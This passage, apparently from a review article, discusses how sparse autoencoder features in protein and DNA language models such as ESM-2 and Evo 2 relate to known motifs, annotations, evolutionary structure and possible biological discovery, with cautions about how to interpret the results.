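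The change helped with known motifs. Across 270 motifs from the Eukaryotic Linear Motif database, the best MotifAE feature for each had a median AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.80 for a standard SAE. Choosing the best of 40,960 features raises both figures, but the comparison is fair because the two dictionaries were the same size.

To describe features without the database, the study collected up to 1,000 stretches of 5 to 30 residues on which each feature was active. It then aligned them and counted how often each amino acid occurred at five positions. This gave patterns for 6,421 features. One pair of features tends to activate on arginines around a histidine (RRHRR), and another on alternating leucine and proline (LPLP).

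Only 146 features closely matched a known motif, so most of the patterns have no counterpart in the database. The clearest ones may be new motifs, according to the study, but a clear pattern isn't necessarily functional. Some are runs of one repeated amino acid, and about 400 features are active almost exclusively on a single amino acid. The alignment program also discards stretches that fit poorly, which makes any pattern look sharper. Applying the same alignment to random stretches of protein would show how much of the sharpness comes from the program.

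Matches to known motifs can also mislead. Feature 27416 matched 17 different motifs, all at the end of the protein chain. It was active in 96% of proteins with a known motif there, but also in 39% of randomly chosen proteins. A label based on any one of the 17 motifs would be too narrow.

The study's other approach uses laboratory measurements instead of database records. The researchers trained an on–off switch for each feature on published measurements of how mutations affect the stability of 412 protein domains, leaving ESM-2 and the SAE unchanged. The switches kept 1,404 features. With only these features, the median correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.61 on test domains dissimilar to the training domains, compared with 0.43 for ESM-2 on the full dataset.

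This can link a feature to a biological property even if no curator has named the pattern. However, "related to stability" is a very broad label, and an individual feature may contribute little because the switches select a group of features that predict stability well together.

### Training features on the annotations

Liu, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *ProtSAE*, instead used annotations to train the SAE. They reserved one feature for each chosen concept, such as a Gene Ontology term, and left the rest free to represent anything else. A small predictor learns from annotated proteins to detect each concept, and it sets the directions of the reserved features. Training to reconstruct the activations can change the strength of a reserved feature but not its direction.

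As expected, ProtSAE's features agreed much better with the databases than those of an ordinary TopK SAE. In protein function prediction, ProtSAE had an average AUC of 0.797, compared with 0.565 for the TopK SAE and 0.751 for a linear classifier on ESM-2's activations. The comparison with the linear classifier is more informative, because ProtSAE and the classifier were both trained on the annotations.

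Liu and colleagues found that the SAE tended to rely on the free features and make little use of the reserved ones, which suggests that Gene Ontology concepts are not the most natural units for reconstructing ESM-2's activations. They added a rule that raises a reserved feature to at least the average activation of the free ones whenever the predictor detects its concept. An active reserved feature therefore shows that the predictor detected the concept, but not that the SAE would have used the feature without the rule.

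ProtSAE could also make discovery harder. Its feature for "iron ion binding" is strongly active across the structure of a TonB-dependent receptor, which takes up iron. An ordinary SAE might split that activity among several narrower features, one of which could mark something not yet annotated. Training on annotations can build the database's gaps into the features, since a protein with a missing annotation counts as a negative example.

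Liu and colleagues measured how well ProtSAE represents known concepts and reconstructs activations. These measurements don't show whether its free features capture fewer new concepts than an ordinary SAE does. Researchers could test this by leaving some known concepts out of training and checking whether the free features recover them as well as an ordinary SAE does.

### Knowledge spread over many features

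Some of what a model has learned may not correspond to any single feature. Goodfire's *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2* (2025) examined how Evo 2 represents the evolutionary relationships between more than 2,400 species of bacteria. For each species, the researchers ran random stretches of DNA covering about 5% of the genome through the model and averaged the layer 24 activations. They chose the stretches independently for each species so two species wouldn't look similar just because the model had received the same gene from both.

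They then linked each species to the 27 others with the most similar averages and measured the shortest path between species along these links. Path length rose roughly in line with evolutionary distance, except at the largest distances. The species therefore seem to lie on a curved surface in the model's activation space, with related species close together. Most of the structure was fairly flat. A projection onto ten dimensions reproduced the evolutionary distances with a correlation of 0.98, or about 0.9 for branches of the tree left out of the fitting.

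Goodfire states that SAEs capture such surfaces poorly, though this study didn't compare the surface with SAE features. There is reason to expect this, because every bacterial sequence comes from somewhere on the tree. A feature that gave its position along one dimension would have to be active almost all the time, which SAE training discourages. An SAE is more likely to cover the surface with many features, each active for one patch of related species. A feature whose patch didn't match a named group would look unannotated, and no single feature would show how closely two species are related.

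The method can't easily find unknown structure, because the researchers fitted the ten dimensions to a tree that biologists had already worked out. Evo 2 may represent the frequencies of short DNA sequences rather than ancestry itself. The frequencies of sequences up to four bases long predicted positions in the ten dimensions with a correlation of about 0.9. Related species inherit similar frequencies, so a model that represented only these frequencies could produce much of the same surface.

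### The case for discovery

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that SAEs are most useful for finding concepts that researchers couldn't have specified in advance. They are responding to disappointing results from SAEs in language models. In one evaluation of 113 classification tasks, classifiers using SAE features did no better than those using the model's own activations. In another, SAEs were worse than simple prompting at steering a model towards a chosen concept. In these tasks, the researchers already knew which concept they wanted, so they could train a detector for it directly.

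SAEs did better when the goal was to find an unknown concept. In one study of what makes people click on news headlines, researchers selected the SAE features that best predicted clicks and had a language model describe them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than several other methods. Jedryszek and Crook argue similarly that in biology, SAEs may suggest new concepts even though supervised methods usually detect known ones better.

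However, Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" if the researcher didn't know that it would answer the question, which is a weaker sense than "unrecorded biology". The concept itself may be familiar. One of their examples is "surprise", which a researcher may understand without knowing that it increases clicks. The viral enhancer found in a DNA model, described earlier, was also unknown in this sense, because nobody expected to find it there even though virologists already knew the sequence.

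The difference matters because Peng and colleagues deal with unreliable features by testing the hypothesis a feature suggests without using the feature again. If a feature suggests "surprise", a person or a language model can mark every surprising headline for the test. This also works in biology if the feature suggests something familiar, such as disulfide bonds. If it suggests a function that nobody has described, no person or language model can say which other proteins have it, so only an experiment can test the hypothesis.

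Claims about biological discovery are mostly cautious. Some features predict a protein's properties but have no known function, and Adams and colleagues present these as hypotheses about unknown mechanisms. *Genome-Factory* (2025), a software library for DNA models, describes its SAE module as an initial step and not a fully validated tool for discovery.

None of these studies reports using an SAE feature to discover a new biological function and then confirming it in a laboratory, though other studies may have. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* tests features against laboratory mutation experiments, but those features already had labels. The MotifAE study used the model's stability features to redesign proteins, but checked the designs only with FoldX, a program that estimates folding energy.

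The closest case is *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction*. Its SAE features suggested two substitutions that might make particular nanobodies more heat-stable, tyrosine at position 104 and methionine at position 41. The researchers simulated nine mutations, including these two, and the direction of the effect agreed with the SAE-based prediction in eight. For both suggested substitutions, the simulation also favoured the chosen position over the two nearby positions tested.

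In simulation, the methionine appeared to stabilise its nanobody by 8.9 kilocalories per mole, which is a reason for caution because it exceeds the total folding stability of many small proteins. The SAE-based prediction was a rise in melting temperature of only 1.1°C, compared with 2.1°C for methionine at the next position. Making the mutant nanobodies and measuring their melting temperatures would show which prediction is right.
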